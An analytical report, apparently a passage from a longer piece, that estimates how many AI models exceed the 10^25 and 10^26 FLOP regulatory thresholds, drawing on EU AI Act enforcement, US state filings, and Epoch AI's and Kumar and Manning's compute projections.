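On 29 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That number is close to the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, but it counts companies, and the duty to publish a summary also applies to general-purpose models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose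 model is 10^23 FLOP.

The other set of requests concerned safety and security. The Commission did not officially name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline. These companies already have several models on the public list, so the article adds little to the count.

The AI Office probably knows much more than it has published. According to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, CADE's summary of Commission guidance, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected to have more after August 2026. Providers must also document a model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from training compute if they don't know it. This gives the AI Office another way to check a compute figure.

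### Filings in California and New York

The state laws could provide evidence about the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses, but it need not state the training compute. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold.

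Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that publishes one because the law requires it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP or started to. But one framework can cover many models, and a company may publish a framework or a transparency report voluntarily. Counting these documents therefore would not give the number of models above the threshold, though they can support other evidence that a model crossed it.

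New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to register with the state. Registration applies to companies, so a register would at most show how many developers consider themselves covered by the act. No official count of models above 10^26 FLOP has been found for either state.

### Code signatures and developers' own figures

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides weaker evidence. Providers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

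Whether a company has signed the safety chapter does not show whether it has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers without such a model can sign, and so can companies that only expect to become providers. Microsoft signed but has no model on the list of 33. Meta, which has two models on the list, declined to sign in July 2025.

Companies have good reasons to sign the code regardless of their models' size. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow it. Other providers have to explain how they comply by different means, and may receive more requests for information.

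A few developers provide better evidence by calculating their own training compute with the EU method. Thomson Reuters calculated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its Thomson models, about a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold. The figure is plausible given the hardware that Chen and colleagues describe. If all the chips ran throughout the final training run, each would have averaged about 70% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, and a B200 is considerably faster than an H100.

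This figure almost certainly leaves out the compute that Alibaba used to train the original Qwen model. Under the one-third rule, Thomson Reuters counts as the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third of that original compute. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters, on more than about 13.5 trillion tokens, a third of Alibaba's compute would exceed 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and Thomson Reuters would not be the provider.

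If Thomson Reuters could not estimate Alibaba's compute, the Commission would apply a much lower cutoff. For an original model without systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and Thomson is well above that. Whether Thomson Reuters legally becomes a new provider could therefore depend on whether it can estimate the compute used for Alibaba's model. Either way, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP would not increase unless Qwen's own training had already brought the total close to that threshold.

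Declarations like this one are most useful for showing that a model falls below a compute threshold. Developers of the largest closed models have more to reveal and usually don't publish a comparable calculation.

### Why the legal count differs from the research count

Even a complete EU list would not match Epoch AI's, because the AI Act covers only models on the EU market. This excludes models offered only in China and models that a developer uses only for research and never puts on the market. The Act applies wherever the provider is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms for the amended text.

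A model can also reach the EU market through another company. If a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product sold in the EU, the model counts as being on the EU market and the developer is its provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the customer becomes the provider instead. A researcher who checked only where developers offer their models would miss these models.

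Older models make the biggest difference for now, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Of the 36 models in the updated research count, 33 came out before the cutoff of 2 August 2025, and two, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, came out later. The remaining model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training according to its entry.

An EU list published before August 2027 could therefore share almost no models with the research count, unless providers notify the EU of older models early. It would consist mainly of newer models, most of which have no public compute estimate. It might also include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is probably above 10^25 FLOP on the EU's cumulative measure.

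A model released in 2026 can still benefit from the transition period if an earlier version was on the EU market before the cutoff, because the Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff. OpenAI has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance if it shares a pre-training run with an earlier OpenAI model sold in the EU, but the obligations already apply if it came from a new run. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether two models share a run may require technical details that are not public.

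### What an official register could settle

A register with compute figures would be especially useful for the newest closed models, for which public estimates are speculative or missing. Reported figures accurate to within 30% would be enough to tell whether nearly any of these models was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They would also be enough for 10^26 FLOP, because providers must report the amount of compute and not just that they have crossed the 10^25 threshold.

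A register that grouped versions by pre-training run would also show how many base models there are, which would settle doubtful cases such as o1, o3 and Grok 4.

A bare list of names, which is all that Article 52 clearly requires, would be much less useful for counting models. It would show which models legally have systemic risk, but some could be below 10^25 FLOP and listed because the Commission had designated them. It would not show which models had passed 10^26 FLOP. A model missing from the list might be too small, not offered in the EU, still in its transition period, or above 10^25 FLOP but left off because its provider had successfully rebutted the presumption of systemic risk.

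## Epoch AI's projection from investment and the spread of model sizes

In May 2025, Epoch AI published a projection of how many large models there will be by 2030. It starts with the largest training run of each year and works down to smaller ones, whereas Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for all models. The projection counts only notable base models.

Epoch AI repeats three steps for each year:

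1. It multiplies hardware investment, hardware price-performance and the length of the run to get the compute of the largest training run.
2. It takes the historical spread of model sizes relative to the largest run, and reshapes it so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of that run.
3. It draws a year's worth of models at random from this distribution and counts those above each threshold.

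### The compute of the largest run

Epoch AI starts from a cluster with about $3 billion of hardware at the beginning of 2025. The figure covers the purchase of chips, servers and networking equipment. It is much higher than the cost of one training run, because a developer can use the same cluster for many runs. The compute is:

C = (investment ÷ price per chip) × peak speed × utilisation × running time

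Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000, including a share of server and networking costs. It assumes utilisation of 20% to 60% and a training run of 100 days. The chip's peak speed depends on whether the developer trains with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $48,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| Chips for $3 billion | 62,500 | 83,000 | 125,000 |
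| Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 990 | 990 | 1,979 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The outer columns are unlikely because they require every input to be at the same end of its range. The middle result almost equals Epoch AI's current estimate for Grok-3, 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but this is weak confirmation because the inputs were partly based on Grok-3. Epoch AI chose $3 billion to match the leading clusters of the time, including the $4 billion cluster that trained Grok-3, and based the 100 days on Grok-3 and GPT-4.

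Epoch AI dates its H100 figures to July 2023, ten months after the chip became available, because models trained on a new chip take time to appear. Hardware has since become cheaper per operation. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI uses, $3 billion would buy about one and a half times as much computing power in early 2025 as in July 2023, which raises the middle estimate of the starting point to 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

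### How fast the largest run grows

In the median scenario, investment in the largest run roughly triples each year. Price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.3, because chips get 1.4 times faster while their prices rise slightly. Runs get about 13% longer. Together these give:

3 × 1.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.4

Epoch AI reports that training compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, and rounding explains the gap. The numbers had to agree, because Epoch AI calculated the growth in investment by dividing the compute trend by the other two factors. The calculation is therefore not separate evidence that compute will keep growing at this rate.

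Direct measurements of hardware costs show slower growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, uses the same rate. It also suggests that training runs may stop getting longer, since a developer that trains for too long risks falling behind a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. If hardware spending grew 1.9-fold a year and run length stayed constant, compute would grow only about 2.5-fold a year. Developers could still exceed that rate by spreading a run across several sites, which Epoch AI expects, or by using more of their existing chips for a single run.

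The median scenario's investment figures are also not quite consistent. If $3 billion tripled every year for five years, it would reach about $730 billion by 2030, but the scenario has $200 billion. To reach $200 billion, investment would have to grow by a factor of 2.3 a year, and compute by a factor of about 3.4.

The $200 billion itself is reasonable. Pilz and colleagues project the same amount for June 2030, but they start from the $7 billion that xAI's whole Colossus system had cost by March 2025 and apply slower growth. The table starts from 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP and shows how much the growth rate affects the largest run.

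| Assumption | Compute growth per year | Largest run at the start of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's stated trend | 4.6 | 1.1 × 10^30 |
| Investment reaches $200 billion | 3.4 | 2.4 × 10^29 |
| Hardware cost grows 1.9 times a year, run length constant | 2.5 | 5 × 10^28 |

Even the lowest of these is 500 times the 10^26 threshold. The growth rate therefore affects the number of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 less than it affects the number above 10^28.

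### From one run to a count of models

To estimate how many models besides the largest would pass a threshold, Epoch AI used the notable models released from 2010 to 2024. It fitted a trend line to their training compute on a logarithmic scale and measured how far each model was above or below the line. It then shifted these distances so that the largest model had a value of 1 and every other model was a fraction of it. The resulting distribution has a few models near the top and many that are far smaller.

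Epoch AI then adjusts the top of the distribution. In the median scenario for 2030, for example, 11 of the 162 notable models should have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI moves models between size ranges until 11 are above that level, while keeping the total number of models and the largest run unchanged.

The expected number of new models above a threshold T in a given year is then:

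n = N × P(r > T / C)

N is the number of notable models that year, C is the compute of the largest run, and r is the compute of a randomly chosen model as a fraction of C. To exceed 10^26 FLOP, a model needs more than a fifth of the largest run's compute when C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but only more than 1/2,400 of it when C is 2.4 × 10^29. As C grows, the yearly count of models above 10^26 would therefore rise even if developers released the same number of models each year.

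### The three scenarios

Epoch AI varies three of its six inputs between scenarios: investment, the number of notable models per year, and the number of models trained with close to as much compute as the largest run.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
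| Models above a tenth of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters they are already building, but disappointing progress discourages them from building much larger ones. Only one or two developers keep up with the largest runs. Epoch AI chose this combination because it gives the lowest plausible counts, and does not consider it especially likely. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy within a few years, and many developers train models close to the largest.

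Epoch AI publishes 80% confidence intervals for each scenario but gives no probabilities for the scenarios themselves. The intervals cover only uncertainty about price-performance, run length and the distribution of model sizes. They leave out the inputs that differ between scenarios, so the interval around the median is narrower than the full uncertainty.

Epoch AI also relied on its staff's judgement to choose the scenarios. In March 2025, 13 staff members forecast how much would be invested in the largest training run in 2028 and how many models would be near the largest in 2027. The chosen trajectories pass close to the average of these forecasts.

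In the median scenario, the cumulative count above 10^26 FLOP is 10 by the start of 2026, about 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Epoch AI has so far put only four models above 10^26 in its tables. The next table compares each year's increase with the number of notable models whose training compute is known. Epoch AI extrapolates that this number will be 61 in 2025 and grow by 18% a year.

| Period | New models above 10^26 FLOP | All notable models with known compute | Share above 10^26 FLOP |
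|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| 2026 | 20 | 72 | 28% |
| 2027 | 50 | 85 | 59% |
| 2028–2029 | 155 | 218 | 71% |

The count grows quickly at first because a larger share of models passes the threshold each year. By 2028 most notable models pass it, so the share can't rise much more and further growth has to come from developers releasing more models. This is why Epoch AI finds that the count accelerates but grows more slowly than an exponential.

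The number of models above higher thresholds grows in the same way, but later. The first models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after the first above 10^26, and there are over 100 of them by 2030. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

The median scenario also implies that roughly 265 to 460 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by 2030. The minimum is the 235 models above 10^26 plus the 31 on the public list that Epoch AI does not place above 10^26. The maximum assumes that every notable model from 2025 to 2029 in the table above crosses 10^25, and adds the 24 that Epoch AI counted by the end of 2024.

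Epoch AI warns that its projections undercount models when a threshold is far below the largest training run. In May 2025, at least 324 models were likely above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP will be about as far below the largest run as 10^23 was in 2025, so the number of models above it could be several times the projected 235.

Some of these extra models might count as notable because of their cost. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP in 2025 could easily cost less than the $1 million criterion. But if a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million now and hardware improves at Epoch AI's rate, it would still cost tens of millions of dollars in 2030. A publicly known model of that size would therefore be notable even if it were far from the frontier, although the historical data behind the projection contain few models so far below the largest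 run.

### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI varied each input from its lowest to its highest value, holding the others constant, to see how much it affects the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models near the largest run has the greatest effect in the first years but hardly any by 2030.

The change happens because the largest run moves further above the threshold. At the start of 2025, the largest run was 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so every model above 10^26 was within a factor of ten of it, and the number of models near the largest run directly limited the count. By the start of 2028, the largest run would be about 2 × 10^28 FLOP even on the slower path to $200 billion. Most models above 10^26 would then use less than a tenth of its compute, so having 3 or 11 models near the largest run would make little difference to the count.

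The number of notable models becomes more important over the same period. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to go from the frontier of training compute in 2025 to an average amount for a notable model in 2030. Doubling the number of notable models would then roughly double the number above the threshold. The shape of the distribution has a large effect on the count throughout the period.

Investment is very uncertain but has a smaller effect on the count. Epoch AI describes the range for 2030 investment as a factor of about 300, although the $30 billion and $1 trillion in its scenarios differ by a factor of only 33. Price-performance and run length matter even less, because each is uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10.

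### Tests against past data

Epoch AI tested its method by using only models released up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, and by 8.5 when it used only data up to 2019.

An error of 5 is fairly small for a threshold that many models pass, such as 10^25 FLOP, where the public list has 19 models from 2024. The same error would be large for 10^26 FLOP, which only a few models passed in 2025. The five-year result is more impressive than it looks because the 2019 data end before GPT-3 and the rapid growth of large language models.

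However, Epoch AI tested a simplified version of its method, which extended the average trend in training compute directly instead of calculating the largest run from investment, price-performance and run length. The tests therefore support the general idea of extrapolating compute and model counts, but not the investment figures or the scenarios built on them. Both tests also made predictions for the same year, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would fail.

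### Will the number of notable models keep growing?

The median scenario assumes that the number of notable models with known compute grows by 18% a year, the average rate since 2010. But the number has fallen slightly since 2021.

Epoch AI thinks the fall is mostly due to incomplete data. A model may take years to collect the 1,000 citations that would make it notable, and developers have become less willing to publish training details. An older copy of the database supports this explanation. It also showed a recent fall, but one that began in an earlier year, as would be expected if Epoch AI keeps adding models late. Epoch AI accepts that part of the fall could be real.

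Whether an exponential trend or a straight line fits the historical data better depends on the period. Epoch AI compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, on which a lower score means a better fit. The straight line fit better for 2010 to 2024 (59 against 71), while the exponential fit better for 2000 to 2024 (112 against 124). Epoch AI used the exponential for its median scenario, partly because the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially. Its conservative scenario uses the straight line, which adds three or four models to each year's total.

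If the number of models followed the straight line and the shares in the table above stayed the same, there would be about 150 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 instead of 235.

The 18% growth rate also covers only models whose compute is known. Epoch AI found that the number of all notable base models, including those with unknown compute, grew by only 12% a year. Extending both trends gives 61 models with known compute out of 88 in 2025, and 140 out of 155 in 2030. The known share would rise from 69% to 90%, even though the developers of the leading closed models now disclose less than they used to. The scenario's own figure for 2030 is 162 models with known compute, more than the projected total of 155 notable models, which is impossible if both trends describe the same database.

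The inconsistency is small compared with the gap between the scenarios, and it may not affect the true number of large models much. But it suggests that the known count will fall short of the projection even if developers train as many models as Epoch AI expects.

### Will the spread of model sizes stay the same?

Epoch AI found no clear trend in the shape of the distribution between 2010 and 2024, so it combined all the years. But individual years differ enough that replacing the distribution from 2010 with the one from 2017 can change the projected count by up to a factor of two.

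There is little evidence about the top of the distribution. In a typical year since 2010, only three models had more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. For the median scenario, Epoch AI assumed that this number would grow by 11% a year, but it describes the trend as weak. For the aggressive scenario, it assumed that 18% of all notable models would be near the largest run. It chose this percentage mainly to match an older staff forecast, in which the average 90th-percentile answer was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

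There are also reasons to expect fewer models near the top than in the past. GPT-5 probably used much less compute than GPT-4.5, and many developers of open-weight models now get good results with less than 10^25 FLOP. If only a few companies keep increasing the size of their largest runs while the rest focus on efficiency, the conservative figure of three would be more accurate. Using that figure would change the 10^26 count most in the first few years.

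Epoch AI's projection does not include algorithmic progress as an input. Existing estimates of that progress range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. It could lower the count, because better methods let a developer reach the same performance with a smaller run, or raise it, because they also make a large run more valuable and may attract more investment. The projection also does not account for developers keeping a model below a threshold to avoid regulation.

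### Is there enough power?

Epoch AI also checked whether the world could supply the resources its scenarios require. It added up the training compute of every model projected for a year, calculated how many of the best available chips would have to run all year to provide it, and multiplied that number by the power each chip would need. In the median scenario, all the models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run.

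Early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios required more power in 2030 than Epoch AI thought feasible, so it cut the 2030 investment in the largest run from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario, and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The table shows the power required after these cuts.

| | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the median scenario | 1 GW | about 50 GW |
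| Training in the aggressive scenario | about 5 GW | about 700 GW |
| All AI data centres worldwide, for comparison | 11 GW (2024 estimate) | about 100 GW (expected) |

Epoch AI considers the median scenario feasible because half of all AI power could go to training. The aggressive scenario would need about as much power as the highest forecast Epoch AI found for all AI data centres, with almost all of it going to training. Hardware for all the models in this scenario could cost up to $13 trillion, nearly half of annual US economic output. Epoch AI calls such a scenario plausible but unlikely.

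More recent data suggest that the hardware for the largest runs is growing fast enough for the median scenario's path to $200 billion, which requires growth of about 3.0 times a year once better price-performance is included. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Compute spending is growing at a similar pace, by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, though both figures include the cost of serving users.

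The conservative scenario's limit of $30 billion already looks low. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 GW across its sites by 2029. The $38 billion covers more than computing hardware, and a developer need not use a whole site for one run, but a cluster worth $30 billion would no longer be exceptional by 2030.

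Powering the largest single run is harder. Pilz and colleagues calculate that a $200 billion system would need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. The power record for a single data centre has been doubling every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, the record would rise from Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025 to more than 9 GW in the spring of 2029. Developers could also spread a run over several locations, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

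The weakest part of the power check is the share of power that goes to training. Epoch AI counted only the runs that produce the projected models, not experiments. If final training runs everywhere got about 5% of all AI compute, the share estimated above for OpenAI, they would get 5 GW of the 100 GW expected in 2030, a tenth of what the median scenario needs.

Developers may well give final runs a larger share in future. Epoch AI estimated in its later report that a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running, and that this capacity was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. On the path to $200 billion, the largest run's share would rise to about 7% in four years, which seems manageable. If training compute instead grew by the stated factor of 4.6 a year, the share would reach about 25%, even allowing for longer runs.

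If the share did not rise and every model in the median scenario had only a tenth of its projected compute, only the models that the scenario places above 10^27 FLOP would exceed 10^26. The 2030 count of models above 10^26 FLOP would fall from 235 to somewhat over 100.

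## The Kumar and Manning projection from total compute

Kumar and Manning's projection, from April 2025, starts with the compute available to the whole field. It runs to the end of 2028 and counts foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. For each year, the method has five steps:

1. Project the total amount of AI compute.
2. Assign part of it to training models that developers release. This part is 40% at first and 30% later.
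3. Decide how much of that training compute the largest run takes.
4. Divide the rest among size bands, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.
5. Draw models of random size in each band until they have used up the band's budget, then count the models above each threshold.

The last step draws models with random amounts of training compute until they use up a band's compute budget. Suppose a band covers models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and has a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the first draws are 8, 3, 5 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the budget is used up after four models. Smaller draws would produce more models from the same budget.

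### How fast total compute grows

In the median case, total compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, which is a weighted mix of two rates, 3.4 and 6.3. If the mix is a plain weighted average, the lower rate has about three-quarters of the weight.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) derived the lower rate for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times more efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, so the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. Dean also expected the leading AI company's share of that compute to grow 1.5-fold a year, so the company's own compute would grow about 3.4-fold.

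The rate of 3.4 therefore describes one company. It works for projecting the whole field only if most training takes place at companies that grow as fast as the leader, but they can't all keep taking a larger share of the world's chips.

More recent data support growth of about fourfold a year for the leading companies but not for the world. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which is faster than Dean expected. But Epoch AI (2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year.

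A growth rate of 4.1 is reasonable for 2026 but harder to defend for 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year from a 20% share while the world total tripled each year, they would have 47% by the end of 2028. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would have 82%, which would leave little for Google, Meta and everyone else.

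### How much compute goes to released models

The assumed training shares also follow Dean, whose forecast assigned training runs 40% of the leading company's compute from 2024 to 2026, 30% in early 2027 and 20% by the end of that year. Dean called this part of the forecast a best guess, while the part containing the growth figures is labelled "uncertain but informed".

OpenAI's reported spending suggests that 40% is too high a share for the final training runs of released models. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on serving users, and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was half of a two-year cost, so it counted the full $2 billion for 2024. Training then made up 44% of the $6.8 billion total, close to Dean's share,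 but the final runs of released models made up only about $500 million, or 7%. OpenAI's training category therefore probably includes a lot of other work.

An overestimate like this matters less if it is constant. The training compute of models released up to 2023 is known from data on the models themselves. If a forecast starts from that figure, only later changes in the share affect the forecast. A fall in the share from 40% to 30% cuts training compute by a quarter, as does a fall from 8% to 6%.

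A more awkward problem is that more training compute may not produce more new models. Dean assumed that a growing share of training compute would go to post-training, and that in 2027 the leading company would keep improving a model from 2026 instead of doing any large pre-training runs. If all developers did this, they could use all the compute in the projection and still produce few new base models. Dean's assumption depends on AI taking over much of AI research in 2027, but the recent shift towards reinforcement learning also suggests that post-training will take a larger share of compute.

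### Dividing the compute among models

Notable models released in 2023 used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total, according to Kumar and Manning. About 90% of this went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The other 10%, or 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, was enough to train 13 models at 10^24 FLOP or 135 at 10^23. A few large runs therefore use most of the compute, even in a year with many smaller models.

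The size of the largest run has a strong effect on how many other models fit into the top band. The following calculation is an illustration, not part of the published projection. Let T be the training compute of all models in a year, L the compute of the largest run, and s its share of the total, so that L = sT. If model sizes in the top band, from L/10 to L, are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average is:

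(L − L/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.39 L

With 90% of the compute in this band, the number of models in it is:

0.9 T / (0.39 L) ≈ 2.3 / s

The top band holds about 5 models if the largest run uses half of all training compute, and about 23 if it uses a tenth, because the same total covers more runs when each is smaller. These counts are averages and do not require any model to be exactly at the top of the band. If one model does use half of all the compute, only about two others fit in the band.

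The largest run's share of total compute is uncertain. GPT-4 accounted for about 16% of the 2023 total, so that year's largest run had at least that share. In Epoch AI's median scenario, total compute is about five times that of the largest run, which implies a share of 20%. The formula then gives 12 models in the top band, close to the scenario's 11 for 2030. Kumar and Manning's median projection is 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, which corresponds to a share of about 15%.

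A share of 15% means training is a little less concentrated than in Epoch AI's scenario. Whether this is realistic depends on how many companies keep up with the leader. The share would be higher, with fewer models near the top, if there were one very large developer, and lower if several developers were equally matched.

### The forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast these cumulative totals for the end of 2028:

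| Threshold | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 45 | 81 | 148 |

The 90% intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and for both thresholds the upper end is about three times the lower end. The intervals extend further above the median than below it, so if the median forecast is far off, it is more likely to be too low. In that forecast, about half of the models above 10^25 FLOP also exceed 10^26 FLOP.

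A simplified version of the method shows how the totals could build up year by year. It is an illustration that uses medians in place of random draws, and it makes these assumptions:

- Training compute starts from 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and grows 4.1-fold a year.
- The fall in the training share from 40% to 30% happens in 2027 and reduces training compute by a quarter from then on.
- The largest run always takes 15% of training compute.
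- Model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale at all levels, not just in the top band. This spread puts exactly 90% of the compute in the top band, which fits the 2023 data.

The number of new models above a threshold X in a given year is then:

n = (1/s) × ln(L / X)

If the largest run is below the threshold, n is zero. The table adds the new models to the four that had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023.

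| Year | All training (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | New above 10^25 | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | Total above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 14 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 24 | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| 2026 | 9.3 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 33 | 75 | 26 | 2 |
| 2027 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 4.3 × 10^27 | 40 | 115 | 51 | 12 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 50 | 165 | 85 | 31 |

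The results for 2028 are 165 and 85, compared with published medians of 165 and 81. They agree partly because the choice of 15% is based on another output of the same projection. Still, the agreement suggests that the forecast depends mostly on a few assumptions and less on the detailed pattern of the size bands.

The world could supply much more compute than the table requires. Dean expected the equivalent of 100 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2027. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^30 operations a year, roughly eleven times the training total for 2028.

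The totals look low next to Dean's figures for a single company. Dean put the leading developer's compute for all purposes in 2025 at 10^28 FLOP, and the 40% for training is 4 × 10^27. The table's total for all released models is only 2.3 × 10^27. The main reason is probably that Dean's training category includes more than final runs, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 also suggests.

### Why growth accelerates in number but slows in percentage terms

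Kumar and Manning describe the growth in both counts as superlinear but subexponential, meaning that each year adds more models than the year before, while the total grows by a smaller percentage each year.

The table shows both patterns. The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 14 in 2024 to 50 in 2028. The total more than doubles in 2025 but grows by only 43% in 2028.

This happens because developers use most of the additional compute to make models larger. When training compute grows 4.1-fold and the largest run keeps the same share, that run also becomes 4.1 times larger. The number of models within a factor of ten of it stays at about 15, but the distance between the threshold and the largest run increases, so more models fall between them. In 2024, the largest run is about eight times the 10^25 FLOP threshold. By 2028, it is about 1,800 times that threshold. This range covers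 a little over three factors of ten, with about 15 new models in each.

Each 4.1-fold increase in compute therefore adds a fixed number to the yearly count:

ln(4.1) / 0.15 ≈ 9.4

If 14 models cross in one year, about 23 or 24 cross in the next and 33 in the one after. The increase is smaller in 2027 because the training share falls. The yearly count would grow exponentially only if the number of models of similar size also grew, for example because many more companies started training very large models.

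A tenfold increase takes about 1.6 years at this growth rate, so the yearly count of models above 10^26 FLOP should reach any given level about 1.6 years after the count above 10^25 FLOP does.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption of the simplified calculation at a time. All counts are totals for the end of 2028.

| Assumption | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
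| Baseline | 165 | 85 |
| Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 115 | 39 |
| Training compute grows 3.4-fold a year | 146 | 68 |
| Training compute grows 6.3-fold a year | 208 | 127 |
| Only a quarter as much training compute from 2024 | 119 | 49 |
| Largest run takes 10% | 225 | 112 |
| Largest run takes 50% | 64 | 37 |

The count above 10^25 FLOP depends most on the largest run's share. Varying this share alone could produce an interval as wide as the published one of 103 to 306 models. The calculation gives about 104 models if the share is 27% and about 307 if it is between 6% and 7%.

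The assumption about the largest run's share also has the least evidence behind it. Outsiders can estimate how fast compute is growing from chip sales and the power supply of data centres. To measure the largest run's share, they would need to know the compute of every substantial run in the same year, including runs for closed models that have no public estimate.

A higher share for the largest run leaves less compute for other models but makes that run larger. The second effect matters more when the threshold is close to the frontier. In 2024, a 10% share would put the largest run at 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so no model would pass 10^26. A 50% share would put it at 2.8 × 10^26, and about two models would pass. By 2028, when the frontier is far above both thresholds, many more models would pass them with the lower share.

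Cutting the amount of compute to a quarter removes only about nine models a year from the count above 10^25 FLOP, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the largest run. The resulting count of 119 models is still inside the published interval, so the doubtful 40% share matters less for this threshold. The count above 10^26 FLOP falls by a larger percentage, from 85 to 49, because that threshold is closer to the frontier.

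Slower growth is a greater risk to the forecast for 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the calculation would give 39 models above 10^26, which is below the published 5th percentile of 45. The count above 10^25 would be 115, within its interval. But 2.5-fold growth may be too low for the next few years, because the leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than that.

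### The test against 2020 to 2023

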